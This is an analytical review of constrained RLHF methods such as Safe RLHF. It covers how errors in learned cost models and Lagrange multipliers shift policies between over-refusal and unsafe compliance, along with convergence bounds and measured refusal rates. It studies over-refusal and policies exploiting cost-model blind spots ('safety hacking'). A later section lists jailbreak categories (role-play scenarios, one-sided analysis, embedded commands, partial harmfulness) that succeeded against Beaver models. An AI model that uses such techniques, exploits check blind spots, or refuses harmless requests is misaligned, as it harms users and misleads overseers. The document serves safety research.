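A constant excess is a simplification. When λ is low, harmful answers incur little penalty, so the excess should grow and speed up the recovery. An excess of 5 would cut the 450 updates to about 45. Harmful answers that the cost model misses add nothing to the excess, so they don't speed up the recovery.

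Some later methods put a ceiling on λ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses the additive rule but confines λ to the range from 0 to 2ρ. Here ρ is how much of the objective a known safe policy gives up compared with the best permissible policy, divided by how far the safe policy's average cost lies below the threshold. If the safe policy gives up 6 points and its cost is 3 below the threshold, ρ is 2 and λ can never exceed 4. Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so Du and colleagues tune ρ by trial.

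In the theoretical version of Du and colleagues' method, the multiplier λ does not depend on a learned cost model. Several annotators label each fresh answer from the current policy as safe or unsafe, and the answer's cost is the log odds of its share of unsafe labels. If nine annotators out of ten call an answer unsafe, its cost is about +2.2. If all ten do, the log odds are infinite, so each answer needs enough annotators that at least one disagrees. This approach would keep the cost model's errors out of λ, but it requires new human labels at every update. Du and colleagues considered that too expensive for their experiments, where they either fixed λ in advance or updated it with the Safe RLHF team's unified cost model.

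### The best policy at a given multiplier

For any fixed λ, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty carries over from ordinary RLHF, with R − λĈ in place of R:

best policy ∝ reference policy × exp((R − λĈ)/β).

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that are equally likely under the reference policy. One is detailed and harmful, with a reward of 2 and an estimated cost of +1. The other is a refusal, with a reward of 0 and an estimated cost of −1. At λ = 1 both score 1, so the best policy gives each of them half the time. With β at 0.1, lowering λ to 0.9 makes the harmful answer 88% likely, and raising λ to 1.1 makes it 12% likely. With β at 1, the same two values of λ make it 55% and 45% likely.

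More generally, a small increase in λ lowers the average estimated cost by the increase times the variance of the estimated costs among the policy's answers to a prompt, divided by β. In the example at λ = 1 the variance is 1, so with β at 0.1, increasing λ by 0.01 lowers the average cost by about 0.1. Strong optimisation therefore makes the policy very sensitive to λ. On a realistic set of prompts the change would be more gradual, because the policy switches answers at different values of λ for different prompts.

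Safe RLHF's own training objective leads to a slightly different formula. Dai and colleagues assign half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost before they divide by 1 + λ, and the penalty that remains is β/2 whatever λ is. The exponent then becomes 2(R − λĈ)/(β(1 + λ)). At λ = 1 this matches the standard formula. As λ grows, the pressure against estimated cost levels off at 2/β per point, which is only twice its value at λ = 1, while the pressure towards reward shrinks to nothing. So when overestimated harm drives λ very high, the main result is that the policy stops learning to be helpful. (The Alpaca examples in the update soften this in practice.)

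### Fixed weights against an adaptive multiplier

Dai and colleagues attribute Safe RLHF's advantage over the seven fixed weights, which ranged from 0.01 to 100, to the multiplier's ability to fall once the policy meets the constraint. By their explanation, a fixed weight strict enough to make Alpaca-7B safe keeps penalising it after it has become safe. They illustrate the multiplier's behaviour with the curves of λ and the average cost from the first round.

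The two-answer example makes it more plausible that the right weight fell between the ones they tried. At β = 0.1, the range of λ that produces a mixture of answers can be narrow, and neighbouring weights in the experiment differed by at least a factor of two.

The KL penalty may also have differed. The published formula for the fixed-weight reward is R − νĈ, where ν is the weight, with no division by 1 + ν. If the runs followed it exactly with β = 0.1, the KL penalty at a weight of 100 was about fifty times weaker, relative to the scores, than Safe RLHF's would be at λ = 100. High-weight policies could then have drifted much further from the reference policy, which alone might have made them less helpful.

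In a smaller comparison, Du and colleagues trained policies at fixed values of λ from 1 to 4 using a method based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The policies trained at 2, 3 and 4 scored better than nearly every rival method on the Safe RLHF team's test prompts, though Beaver-v3 scored higher. They then continued training the λ = 2 policy for less than an hour with an adaptive λ, which improved its scores considerably. The extra training might explain part of the gain. The scores also came from Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models, and the unified cost model that adjusted λ was trained partly on the same data as the first-round cost model, so any mistakes the two cost models shared would have counted as improvements.

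The evidence that an adaptive multiplier produces a better policy than a well-chosen constant is weak. The multiplier clearly saves developers from training a policy at each of many weights, because they can specify a tolerable level of cost instead. But the policy then depends on where the cost model puts zero. If every cost estimate is 1 too high, the excess over the limit is also 1 too high at every update, and λ keeps rising until the policy has lowered its cost enough to compensate.

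### Computing the multiplier before training

The closed form also allows developers to find λ before they train anything. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, substitute the best policy for each λ back into the Lagrangian. This leaves the dual function, which depends on λ alone. Written in terms of cost, it is

D(λ) = β · E[ ln E_ref[ exp((R − λ(Ĉ − τ))/β) ] ],

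where the inner average is over the reference policy's answers to a prompt and the outer average is over prompts. D is convex, so it has no false minima. Its slope at any λ equals τ minus the average estimated cost of the best policy for that λ. At the lowest point the slope is zero and the average cost is exactly τ, unless the constraint holds without any penalty, in which case the best λ is 0. In the two-answer example with τ = 0, the lowest point is at λ = 1.

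Huang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the Safe RLHF team's Alpaca-7B, scored them with the first-round reward and cost models, and minimised D by gradient descent. They then trained the policy once at the resulting λ, using a version of DPO in which R − λĈ determined which answer in each pair was better. Developers can reuse the scored answers for any threshold or β, whereas Safe RLHF needs a new training run for each.

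Researchers tested a constrained RLHF method at eight levels of strictness and compared the safety gain predicted by the dual function with the gain the trained policies achieved. The two agreed closely. Both figures came from Safe RLHF's cost model, so the agreement shows that the optimisation worked, but it could have been just as close if the cost model missed a lot of harm.

Their constraint requires the policy's average estimated cost to be lower than the reference policy's by a chosen margin, whereas Safe RLHF requires it to be below a fixed threshold. If the cost model adds 4 to the cost of every answer about medicines, the error raises both averages equally and cancels out. Errors that differ between answers to the same prompt do not cancel. However, a margin only specifies how much safer the policy must become, which may not be enough if the reference policy is very unsafe.

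Huang and colleagues also prove a bound for inaccurate models. If the cost model's estimate of the difference in cost between two answers is typically off by no more than ε, the policy misses its safety margin by at most a constant times ε. However, ε is an average over the reference policy's answers, and the trained policy may often give answers that the reference policy hardly ever gives. At β = 0.1, a badly misjudged answer with a probability of one in ten thousand under the reference policy barely affects ε but could come to dominate the trained policy. The calculation of λ can also miss such an answer, which has only about a 1.3% chance of appearing among 128 samples.

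The bound also assumes that the truly best policy still satisfies the constraint under the estimated costs. Du and colleagues object that this is hard to verify. The assumption could well fail when the cost model overestimates harm, because the best policy might then appear to violate the constraint.

### Oscillation

Safe RLHF adjusts λ and the policy together, and each adjustment changes what the other should be. If λ is too high, the policy becomes cautious, the average cost drops below the threshold and λ starts to fall. It keeps falling until the average rises past the threshold again, and by then λ may be far too low. The policy then becomes more harmful, λ rises, and the cycle repeats.

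Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, trace the problem to the method itself, which is called primal-dual because it updates both the policy (the primal variable) and λ (the dual variable). In the simplest case, one side changes a number x to increase x·y while the other changes a number y to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0, but when both sides take gradient steps at the same time, they circle the solution and move slightly further away at each step. With a step size of 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps.

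The average position over many steps can still be close to the solution, and much of the existing theory concerns averages. For example, Du and colleagues' guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the iterations. But developers normally deploy the last policy, and if training oscillates, how harmful that policy is depends on when they stop.

The KL penalty damps the oscillation by pulling the policy back towards the reference policy, but the damping may be too weak. Li and colleagues show this with one prompt and two answers. The first answer has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and the constraint allows the first at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives the first answer 30% of the time, so it is the best policy, and the correct λ is 1. With β at 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and λ, the plain method still oscillates without settling.

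By a rough calculation, simultaneous updates spiral outwards near the solution when the step size for λ exceeds β divided by the variance of the cost, which here is 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24. With a step size of 0.2, the plain method would settle, although slowly. A smaller β lowers the limit on the step size, so stronger optimisation makes training less stable.

Li and colleagues propose an optimistic primal-dual method, which bases each update on a prediction of the next one. In their experiments, λ responds to twice the current excess minus the previous excess. If the excess falls from 1.0 to 0.6, the ordinary rule uses 0.6 and the optimistic rule uses 0.2, on the assumption that the fall will continue. If the excess then reaches 0.2, the optimistic rule uses −0.2 and begins to lower λ before the average reaches the threshold, so λ overshoots less.

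The last policy provably converges to the solution at a geometric rate if training can set the probability of each answer directly. For a neural network, the proof guarantees only that the policy ends up near the solution, and how near depends on the sampling and numerical errors in the updates.

They also tested the method on Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the plain version ended with worse safety scores. However, they deliberately chose settings that would make the plain version unstable. The learning rate for the policy was about five times Safe RLHF's, and the step size for λ was 0.5, compared with at most 0.04 in Safe RLHF. The experiment therefore does not show that Safe RLHF's own training runs oscillated.

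The optimistic method addresses instability, and its guarantee concerns the solution of a problem defined by estimated cost. Li and colleagues trained and evaluated the policies with the same reward and cost models, so their results cannot show what happens when the estimates are wrong. The prediction step might make one kind of error worse. If the policy moves into a blind spot in the cost model, the average estimated cost falls just as it would if the answers had become safer, and the optimistic rule lowers λ sooner than the ordinary rule would.

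## How each kind of cost error shifts the policy

Cost-model errors of the same average size can affect the policy very differently. An error that adds the same amount to the cost of every answer to a request can affect the policy only through λ. An error that changes the costs of only some answers directly changes the relative probabilities the policy gives them, and usually changes λ too.

### A policy that can only comply or refuse

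Suppose half of the training requests are harmless and half are harmful, and the policy either complies or refuses. Complying with a harmful request has a cost of +4, and every other response has a cost of −2. For every request, complying gets 2 more points of reward than refusing. The reference policy complies half the time, β is 1 and τ is −1.7.

For a single request, the closed-form policy reduces to

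odds of complying = exp(2 − λ · gap),

where the gap is the estimated cost of complying minus the estimated cost of refusing. On a harmless request the gap is 0, so the odds are about 7.4 to 1 at any λ, and the policy refuses 12% of the time. (With so strong a KL penalty, some over-refusal carries over from the reference policy.) On a harmful request the gap is 6. If p is the rate of unsafe compliance, the average cost is −2 + 3p, which equals the threshold when p is 10%. That takes a λ of 0.70. Without the constraint, the policy would comply with 88% of harmful requests.

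The table gives the best policy under several cost errors, with τ still at −1.7. Each λ is the value at which the estimated average meets the threshold.

| Cost error | λ | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | True average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 10% | 12% | −1.70 |
| Every cost 0.2 too high | 0.89 | 3.3% | 12% | −1.90 |
| Every cost 0.2 too low | 0.60 | 17% | 12% | −1.50 |
| Every cost multiplied by 1.1 | 0.56 | 15% | 12% | −1.55 |
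| Complying with harmless requests costs 1 too much | 1.61 | under 0.1% | 40% | −2.00 |
| Complying with half of the harmful requests costs −2 | 0.56 | 54% | 12% | −0.38 |

### A misplaced zero or a stretched scale

If the cost model adds a constant k to every cost, the constraint E[C] + k ≤ τ is the same as E[C] ≤ τ − k. The constant also drops out of the policy formula, because it multiplies the probability of every answer by the same factor. The policy is therefore the same as with correct costs and a threshold of τ − k. When every cost is 0.2 too high, the effective limit is −1.9, and unsafe compliance falls to 3.3%. Developers who knew k could undo the error by adding k to the threshold. A misplaced zero, which may explain the scores in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, would be this kind of error.

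A constant error stops being mild once it uses up all the room under the threshold. In the example, a policy that refuses every harmful request has an average cost of −2, which is 0.3 below the threshold. If every cost is 0.4 too high, that policy scores −1.6 and no policy can meet the threshold, so λ rises for as long as training continues. Under Safe RLHF's update rule, with a step size of 0.04 and a policy that keeps pace with λ, λ goes from 1 past 10 in about 210 updates and keeps accelerating. Chittepu and colleagues point out that the best λ need not be finite, and they search for it only between 0 and a ceiling. If no policy can meet the threshold, their search returns the ceiling, which the developers chose.

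Under the standard objective, over-refusal in the example stays at 12% even if λ grows without bound, because the cost gap on harmless requests is zero. Safe RLHF divides the objective by 1 + λ, so the exponent on harmless requests becomes 4/(1 + λ). Over-refusal is then 7.9% with correct costs and 10.4% when every cost is 0.2 too high. As λ grows without bound, it approaches 50%, the reference policy's own rate. So in Safe RLHF as published, a constant overestimate can produce some over-refusal even when the cost model doesn't confuse harmless answers with harmful ones.

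A scale error, in which the cost model multiplies every cost by s, changes the constraint to E[C] ≤ τ/s. With τ at 0, as in Safe RLHF's first round, the limit doesn't move, λ settles at 1/s times its correct value, and the policy is unchanged. With a negative τ, inflating costs (s > 1) loosens the limit, because safe answers also score as safer than they are. Multiplying every cost by 1.1 moves the effective limit from −1.7 to about −1.55 and raises unsafe compliance to 15%. Doubling every cost raises it to 38%.

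Shrunken costs have the opposite effect. Multiplying them by 0.9 lowers unsafe compliance to 3.7%, and at 0.85 or below no policy meets the limit at any finite λ. Shrinkage may have affected Safe RLHF's later rounds, which combined a threshold of −3 with the penalty on squared costs. Both that penalty and label noise shrink costs. If the costs shrank by a fifth, a threshold of −3 would have required a true average of −3.75.

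With a fixed λ, a constant error has no effect, and a stretched scale makes the policy stricter because it increases the penalty on every harmful answer. At λ = 0.70, multiplying the costs by 1.1 lowers unsafe compliance from 10% to 6.8%, whereas the adaptive multiplier raises it to 15%. The same error can therefore make the policy stricter or looser, depending on how developers set λ.

### Errors on one kind of request

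Suppose the cost model overestimates the cost of every answer to a harmless request, including refusals, by 0.4. Half of the requests are harmless, so the average cost rises by 0.2, and the policy is the same as the one in the table for costs that are all 0.2 too high. Unsafe compliance falls from 10% to 3.3%, and the policy's behavior on harmless requests doesn't change. If the cost model instead underestimates these costs by 0.4, unsafe compliance rises to 17%, even though its cost estimates for answers to harmful requests are all correct.

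An error of k on every answer to a share w of the requests shifts the threshold by w·k, so errors on different topics can cancel. If answers to harmless requests score 1 too high, answers to harmful requests score 1 too low, and the two kinds of request are equally common, the average cost, λ and the policy are all still correct. Such errors are likely because rankings don't fix the constant added to the costs of all answers to a request. Huang and colleagues replace the threshold with a margin, which removes these errors but not errors of scale. If the model's costs are 1.1 times the true ones, a required improvement of 1.2 shrinks to about 1.09.

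Averaging also makes the effect of the threshold depend on the mix of training requests. If only a tenth of the requests in the example were harmful, an average of −1.7 would permit compliance with half of them, even with every cost correct. If only a twentieth were harmful, the policy would meet the limit with λ at 0 and comply with 88% of them. Dai and colleagues limited this problem by training largely on safety prompts, but their threshold would be a much weaker constraint on ordinary traffic. One experiment in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) starts from a model whose average cost is already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers are unsafe.

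*Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, splits the average into two. One limit applies to the rate of actionable help on harmful prompts and the other to the rate of refusal on harmless prompts, each with its own multiplier. The training data determine which group a prompt belongs to, and a scorer judges only the response. The paper's reasons are that such models over-flag harmless requests and that a reward that depended on the prompt would push the policy towards refusing everything. With separate limits, the share of harmful prompts no longer matters, and errors on harmless answers can't use up the allowance for harmful ones. The limits still apply to the rates the scorer reports, so responses it misjudges would still be miscounted.

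### Errors in the gap between complying and refusing

Over-refusal becomes severe when the cost model overestimates the cost of helpful answers to harmless requests but scores refusals correctly. In the example, suppose the model assigns a cost of −1 instead of −2 to complying with a harmless request. Complying then has a cost 1 higher than refusing, so λ penalizes it. With λ still at 0.70, the error would directly raise over-refusal from 12% to 21%.

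The indirect effect is about twice as large. At 88% compliance, harmless answers now add 0.44 to the average cost, but the limit leaves room for only 0.3 even if the policy refuses every harmful request. The policy can meet the limit only by refusing harmless requests too, so λ rises to 1.61, over-refusal reaches 40%, and unsafe compliance drops below 0.1%. With an error half as large, harmless answers add less than 0.3, so λ is only 0.90 and over-refusal is 17%. Small improvements to a cost model could therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much of the available room the errors were using.

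Developers who noticed the problem might loosen the threshold. Raising τ to −1.31 would return λ to 0.70 and unsafe compliance to 10%, but over-refusal would stay at 21%. Moving the threshold fully reverses a constant error, but it only partly reverses this one because any λ above zero still penalises the misjudged answers.

An error can also be severe but narrow. Suppose one harmless request in ten contains an alarming word, and the cost model scores helpful answers to these requests at +4, as if they were harmful. The policy then refuses 91% of these requests. λ hardly moves, from 0.70 to 0.72, and unsafe compliance falls slightly, to 9%. The training curves would look normal. Overall over-refusal is 20%, but it would still be 12% on a test set without alarming words.

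Overestimating the harm of refusals can make the policy unsafe. If the cost model gave refusals of harmful requests the same +4 as compliance, the cost gap between them would be zero and no λ could discourage compliance. The average cost would stay at +1 and λ would grow without limit, but the policy would still comply with 88% of harmful requests. The murder refusal that scored 0.985 in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* suggests that cost models can make this kind of error, though the effect on a policy would depend on how a compliant answer to the same question scored.

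### Blind spots

Now let the cost model miss one kind of harm completely. Complying with half of the harmful requests still costs +4, and complying with the other half scores −2, the same as a safe answer. On the hidden half the gap is zero, so the policy follows the reward and complies 88% of the time, with the KL penalty alone holding it back. (A smaller β would bring this close to 100%.)

The policy also becomes less safe on the visible half of the harmful requests. These make up only a quarter of all requests and can use the whole 0.3 of room by themselves, so λ falls to 0.56 and the policy complies with 20% of them, twice the correct rate. If a share b of the harmful requests is hidden, the policy complies with 10%/(1 − b) of the rest. This rate reaches 50% when b is 80%, and once b passes about 89% the constraint no longer binds and λ is 0.

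Constrained training lowered the estimated average cost from −1.25 to exactly −1.7, so it succeeded by the cost model's measure. But the true average cost rose from −0.5 to about −0.38, so the policy is now slightly more harmful than the reference policy, which complied with half of all harmful requests.

Human labels would not fix this if developers used them only to set λ, as in the theoretical version of the method by Du and colleagues. The policy itself has to be trained on a corrected cost. Otherwise, the labels would show that the average cost was too high, and λ would rise. The policy would then almost stop complying with visibly harmful requests, but the hidden half would still have a gap of zero, so compliance there would stay at 88%.

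Partial underestimation has a different effect. If the cost model scores compliance with the hidden half at +1 instead of −2, the policy complies about a third of the time, and those responses keep adding to the estimated average cost. λ rises to 0.90, and unsafe compliance on the visible half falls to 3.3%. Even at a score of −1, which counts as safe, unsafe compliance on the visible half is 7%, slightly lower than with correct costs, while the policy complies with 78% of the underestimated half. Control over visible harm loosens only when the cost model misses the other harm almost entirely.

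A cost model can also have blind spots and overestimate the cost of harmless answers at the same time. If it scores complying with harmless requests 1 too high and misses half of the harmful requests, λ settles at 1.60. The policy then refuses 40% of harmless requests and complies with 44% of harmful ones, nearly all of which are requests the cost model misses. Tightening the threshold would increase refusals without reducing compliance with those requests, while loosening it would reduce refusals but increase compliance with the harmful requests the cost model detects. A developer who saw only the refusals would probably conclude that the policy was too safe.

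The spillover from hidden to visible harm comes from averaging. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a system that instead draws several answers from a frozen policy and keeps only those that pass a learned safety check. It uses the term "safety hacking" for an output that passes the check but violates the true constraint. A blind spot allows safety hacking there too, but each answer must pass on its own score, so hidden harm makes no room for visible harm.

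### Proven limits on the violation

The example works because the true costs are known. For real models, theorists have tried to bound how far the true average can exceed the threshold when the estimated average meets it. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, prove such a bound for a method that trains the policy for helpfulness first, with KL penalty β, and then for safety, with penalty β/λ. The two steps lead to the same policy as training for both at once, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. Their bound, written in terms of cost, is

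true average harm − τ ≤ E[ αU · exp(2Γ/β) ].

U measures how poorly the safety data cover an answer, and with high probability the estimated cost of that answer is off by at most αU. The average is over the answers that the truly best policy would give. Γ adds up the possible errors behind the policy: the largest error in the reward, the correct λ times the largest error in the cost, and B times the error in λ, where B is a cap on the size of the scores.

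Because the policy formula is exponential in an answer's combined score, an error of Γ in that score can change the answer's probability by a factor of exp(Γ/β). The rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1 can contribute the same factor again. With Γ at 0.5, the combined factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Wachi and colleagues used β values of 0.1 and 0.01 in their experiments. At 0.1, the combined factor stays below 2 only if Γ is under 0.035, and no cost model in this field is likely to be nearly that accurate.

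The blind spot shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose the data coverage term matched the errors exactly, at 6 for the hidden harmful answers and 0 for everything else, and B is 4, the largest cost in the example. The bound then permits a violation of about 2,000 points. The actual violation is 1.3, and it could not exceed 5.7 because no cost in the example exceeds +4. The formula correctly identifies the factors that matter, which are accurate estimates, a good λ and a strong KL penalty, but it gives no useful guarantee for a particular model.

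It also rests on several assumptions:

- The true reward and cost are linear functions of features that the learned models share, so the cost model can represent true harm and lacks only data.
- The training labels reflect the true cost apart from random noise. If annotators consistently marked political discussion as unsafe, more data would make the estimate more confident and no more accurate.
- Some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare (the Slater condition). Wachi and colleagues reasonably observe that a policy that refuses anything risky will do, but with every estimated cost 0.4 too high, even that policy fails the estimated constraint in the example.
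- The trained policy is the exact optimum for the estimated scores.

Du and colleagues object that the bound contains the gap between the correct λ and the λ used, which could be unbounded because the method has no procedure for learning λ. This objection is slightly overstated, since Wachi and colleagues confine λ to a finite range in the proof. But the upper limit of that range grows as the slack in the Slater condition shrinks, and the gap is inside the exponential. Wachi and colleagues consider repeated updates of λ too slow and unstable given how noisy language model evaluations are, so in practice they try several values of β/λ or average the weights of a helpful model and a cautious one.

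Huang and colleagues have a bound without the exponential. The detailed version of their theorem replaces the constant with an explicit expression:

shortfall in the safety margin ≤ (ε/√2) · (1 + √E_ref[(policy/reference policy)²]).

Here ε is the typical error in the estimated difference between two of the reference policy's answers, and the expression under the root is the average squared ratio of the two policies' probabilities. In the blind spot example, restated with a margin of 0.45, ε is 2.1 and the bound is about 3.4, while the actual shortfall is 0.57. The bound is loose but of the right order of magnitude.

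Strong optimisation raises the bound by increasing the ratio term. Suppose the cost model underestimates the cost of one answer by 6 points, and the reference policy gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts, so ε is only 0.085. If training makes the policy give this answer nearly every time, the ratio term is 100 and the bound is 6.06, which is close to the actual shortfall of almost exactly 6.

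Huang and colleagues' theorem limits both lost helpfulness and the safety shortfall. The limit on lost helpfulness assumes that the truly best policy meets the estimated constraint, which Du and colleagues call hard to verify. The limit on the safety shortfall uses only the trained policy's compliance with that constraint. When a cost model overrates harm, therefore, the limit on lost helpfulness is the one that fails, most likely through over-refusal.

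Errors in λ can also come from too little sampling. Chittepu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a λ estimated from a limited number of prompts and answers, but it does not cover errors in the cost model, which they take as given. Huang and colleagues found that the computed λ tended to be too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, particularly under strict margins. Overestimating λ in this way makes the policy somewhat too strict.

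Du and colleagues' later bound on the violation has no factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks. It depends on the number of training rounds, the number of human labels behind each update of λ, and how well the preference data cover the answers of both the best policy and the policies reached during training. A weaker KL penalty still matters because it lets the policy move to answers that the data do not cover. The bound also assumes that each prompt-answer pair is a separate quantity to learn, so it grows with the number of possible pairs. Ten-word answers from a vocabulary of 1,000 words give 10^30 possibilities per prompt.

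Du and colleagues also analyse a version that collects new comparisons during training and adds a bonus that steers the policy towards answers the data cover poorly. Its bound no longer depends on the coverage of the original data. In principle, this would remove blind spots caused by missing data, because the policy would produce answers missing from the cost model's training data and people would judge them. However, the guarantee only becomes strong once the number of rounds exceeds the number of possible prompt and answer pairs, which no training run could approach.

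## Over-refusal and unsafe compliance measured in trained models

The worked example showed how each cost error would change a policy if nothing else went wrong. To measure this in a real model, researchers would have to train one policy against an accurate cost model and another against a faulty one, keeping the prompts, reward model, threshold and β the same, then measure over-refusal and unsafe compliance in both. None of the language model studies below did this, so factors other than the cost model may have contributed to each result.

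### Safe RLHF's own comparisons

Dai and colleagues came closest to testing this when they replaced the cost model with the raw output of a plain safety classifier, which improved harmlessness much less. The comparison seems fairly clean. If they kept the first-round threshold of 0, a difference in scale between the two signals should not have mattered much, because rescaling a signal does not change whether it is above or below 0. The result therefore suggests that the quality of the harm signal affects the policy. But they measured the outcome as a win rate against Alpaca-7B, judged by GPT-4, which does not show whether the weaker signal also changed how often the policy refused harmless requests.

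In a second comparison, the team trained a policy by ordinary RLHF on the single overall rankings of the first-round answers. Helpfulness rose notably, but harmlessness rose far less than under Safe RLHF. The different labels, the lack of a cost model or the lack of a multiplier could each explain the gap.

GPT-4 was also not an independent judge of what counts as harm. Its instructions for scoring harmlessness list the same fourteen categories that the crowdworkers used, and they credit an answer that either avoids a political controversy or handles it neutrally. A policy that had learned to dodge political questions because the cost model overrated their harm would lose nothing on that item. (The instructions do ask for helpful information once an answer is safe, which gives some credit back to the policy that engages.)

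The team's faster, model-based evaluation has a more serious version of this problem. It used the unified cost model to score every policy's answers. That model learned from the same crowdworkers' labels as the cost models used in training, so any mistakes in those labels would affect both. The unified model scored about half of Alpaca-7B's answers above zero, which fits the 53.08% that people flagged as harmful. But Alpaca-7B is an easy case because it wrote the first-round answers that the cost models learned from. A comparison for Beaver-v3, where people flagged 2.45%, would be more useful, but the published scatter plot doesn't include a matching percentage.

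Later researchers have reused these models as judges. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, the first-round Beaver reward and cost models supplied the training signal and scored the results. The researchers did not trust the two models on a second dataset, whose prompts came from a different distribution, so they used GPT-4o there. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026), which steers a model's answers as it writes them, still relies on the Beaver models as its main automated judge and supports that choice with 100 human-annotated responses. A sample of that size can catch a generally unreliable judge, but if the judge agreed with people on 90 responses, its true agreement rate could still be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. If the judge consistently misjudged a type of response that made up 2% of cases, about two examples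 would appear in the sample.

Dai and colleagues published no results on XSTest or on OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless requests that look risky. An outside measurement of a Safe RLHF policy does exist in the *Certifiable Safe RLHF* experiments, where human judges gave its XSTest answers a combined score of 0.89. If a is the failure rate on harmless prompts and b the failure rate on harmful ones, the score's 70/30 weighting gives

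0.7a + 0.3b = 0.11.

At one extreme, the policy failed on about 16% of the harmless prompts and handled every harmful prompt correctly. At the other, it failed on about 37% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overestimating harm would push a policy towards the first extreme and underestimating it towards the second, so the combined score cannot distinguish the two errors.

### Attacks on the earlier Beaver models

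The best evidence that Safe RLHF's policies were unsafe in ways that training had missed comes from the team's own red teaming. Dai and colleagues sorted the successful attacks into four types:

- **Partial harmfulness.** The model refused but included harmful material in the refusal, or gave the material first and criticised it afterwards.
- **Scenario assumptions.** The prompt asked the model to play a role or to imagine itself in a particular setting.
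- **Contradictory analysis.** The prompt asked only for the positive side of something harmful.
- **Embedded commands.** The prompt dictated part of the wording, or hid a harmful instruction among several others.

Beaver-v1 gave the harmful answer in four of the five published examples, and Beaver-v2 gave it in the fifth. These models often declined direct requests for a harmful judgment but gave the same judgment when asked to present it as a character's opinion or as the output of a short computer program. Beaver-v3 refused all five prompts.

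Some of these failures may have occurred because the cost model underestimated harm, and partially harmful answers are the most likely case. Because Alpaca-7B's answers fell into fairly distinct safe and unsafe groups, the first cost model was probably trained on few that were half refusal and half harmful instructions. If it had learned to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, the policy could have earned reward for the harmful half while the cost model still scored the whole answer as fairly safe. However, Pandit and colleagues found refusals that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as very harmful, an error that would push the policy away from refusing. Dai and colleagues regard partial harmfulness as an intermediate state that a model passes through as it becomes both more helpful and more harmless.

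They attribute the other three types to language models' tendency to follow instructions. The reward model could contribute to this, because one trained on helpfulness rankings should favour answers that follow the prompt closely. A harmful answer in the requested role or format could then earn enough reward to outweigh a correctly estimated cost. Two other explanations don't involve an error in either model. The policy may never have been trained on prompts like these, and the first-round threshold allowed some harmful answers.

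Running the first-round cost model on Beaver-v1's harmful answers would narrow down the cause. Scores well below zero would show that the model underestimated the harm, but if they were well above zero, the model had correctly rated the answers as harmful and the fault lay elsewhere in training. Dai and colleagues don't report those scores.

Beaver-v3's improvement is also inconclusive. Between the first and third rounds, the team changed the prompts, the cost model, the threshold, the reference policy and the weight on the original Alpaca examples. The paper doesn't describe any red teaming of Beaver-v3. The evaluation prompts included a tenth of those from each red-teaming phase, but researchers had written these to defeat Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2. The 2.45% harmful response rate therefore shows that Beaver-v3 resisted attacks the team already knew about, and a new round of red teaming might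 well have found more that worked.

### Both rates across 21 models

Studies of finished models have measured over-refusal and unsafe compliance much more thoroughly. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks and collected more than 7.1 million answers. Two large language models from different families classified each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table gives results for five of the models on OR-Bench.

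| Model | Over-refusal | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, effectively zero. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to +0.41, so the audit does not rule out a moderate trade-off.

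Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones. In the worked example, a cost model that overestimated the cost of harmless answers and missed half of the harmful ones produced the same combination of failures. However, Al Hasan and Biswas did not examine how any of the models was trained, and a model with little safety training, or safety training mostly in another language, could fail in the same two ways without a cost model. None of the models they name is a Beaver model. Their results are an example of a full measurement of the operating point, but they don't show whether a cost error put a model there.

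The lack of correlation across models is also weak evidence of what happens when developers adjust a single model. *LLM-VA* (2026) compares several ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B (shifting its internal activations while it generates text) and reports the over-refusal and unsafe compliance rates for each.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe compliance, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest |
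|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.05% | 48.22% | 16.57% |
| AlphaSteer | 1.37% | 61.87% | 27.07% |
| Steer | 0.15% | 85.60% | 49.17% |

The strongest steering reduced unsafe compliance by 2.9 points but increased over-refusal by 37 points. Another intervention in the same comparison cut over-refusal on XSTest to 6.63%, while compliance with XSTest's harmful prompts rose from 0% to 4.02%. The trade-off within one model can therefore be steep. Models differ from each other mainly in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a better model can do well on both rates. Tightening a threshold, like steering, makes a policy stricter without making it better at telling the two kinds of request apart. An error in the cost model can make the policy worse at telling them apart. Steering changed both rates here without a cost model, so an imbalance between them is weak evidence of a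 cost error.

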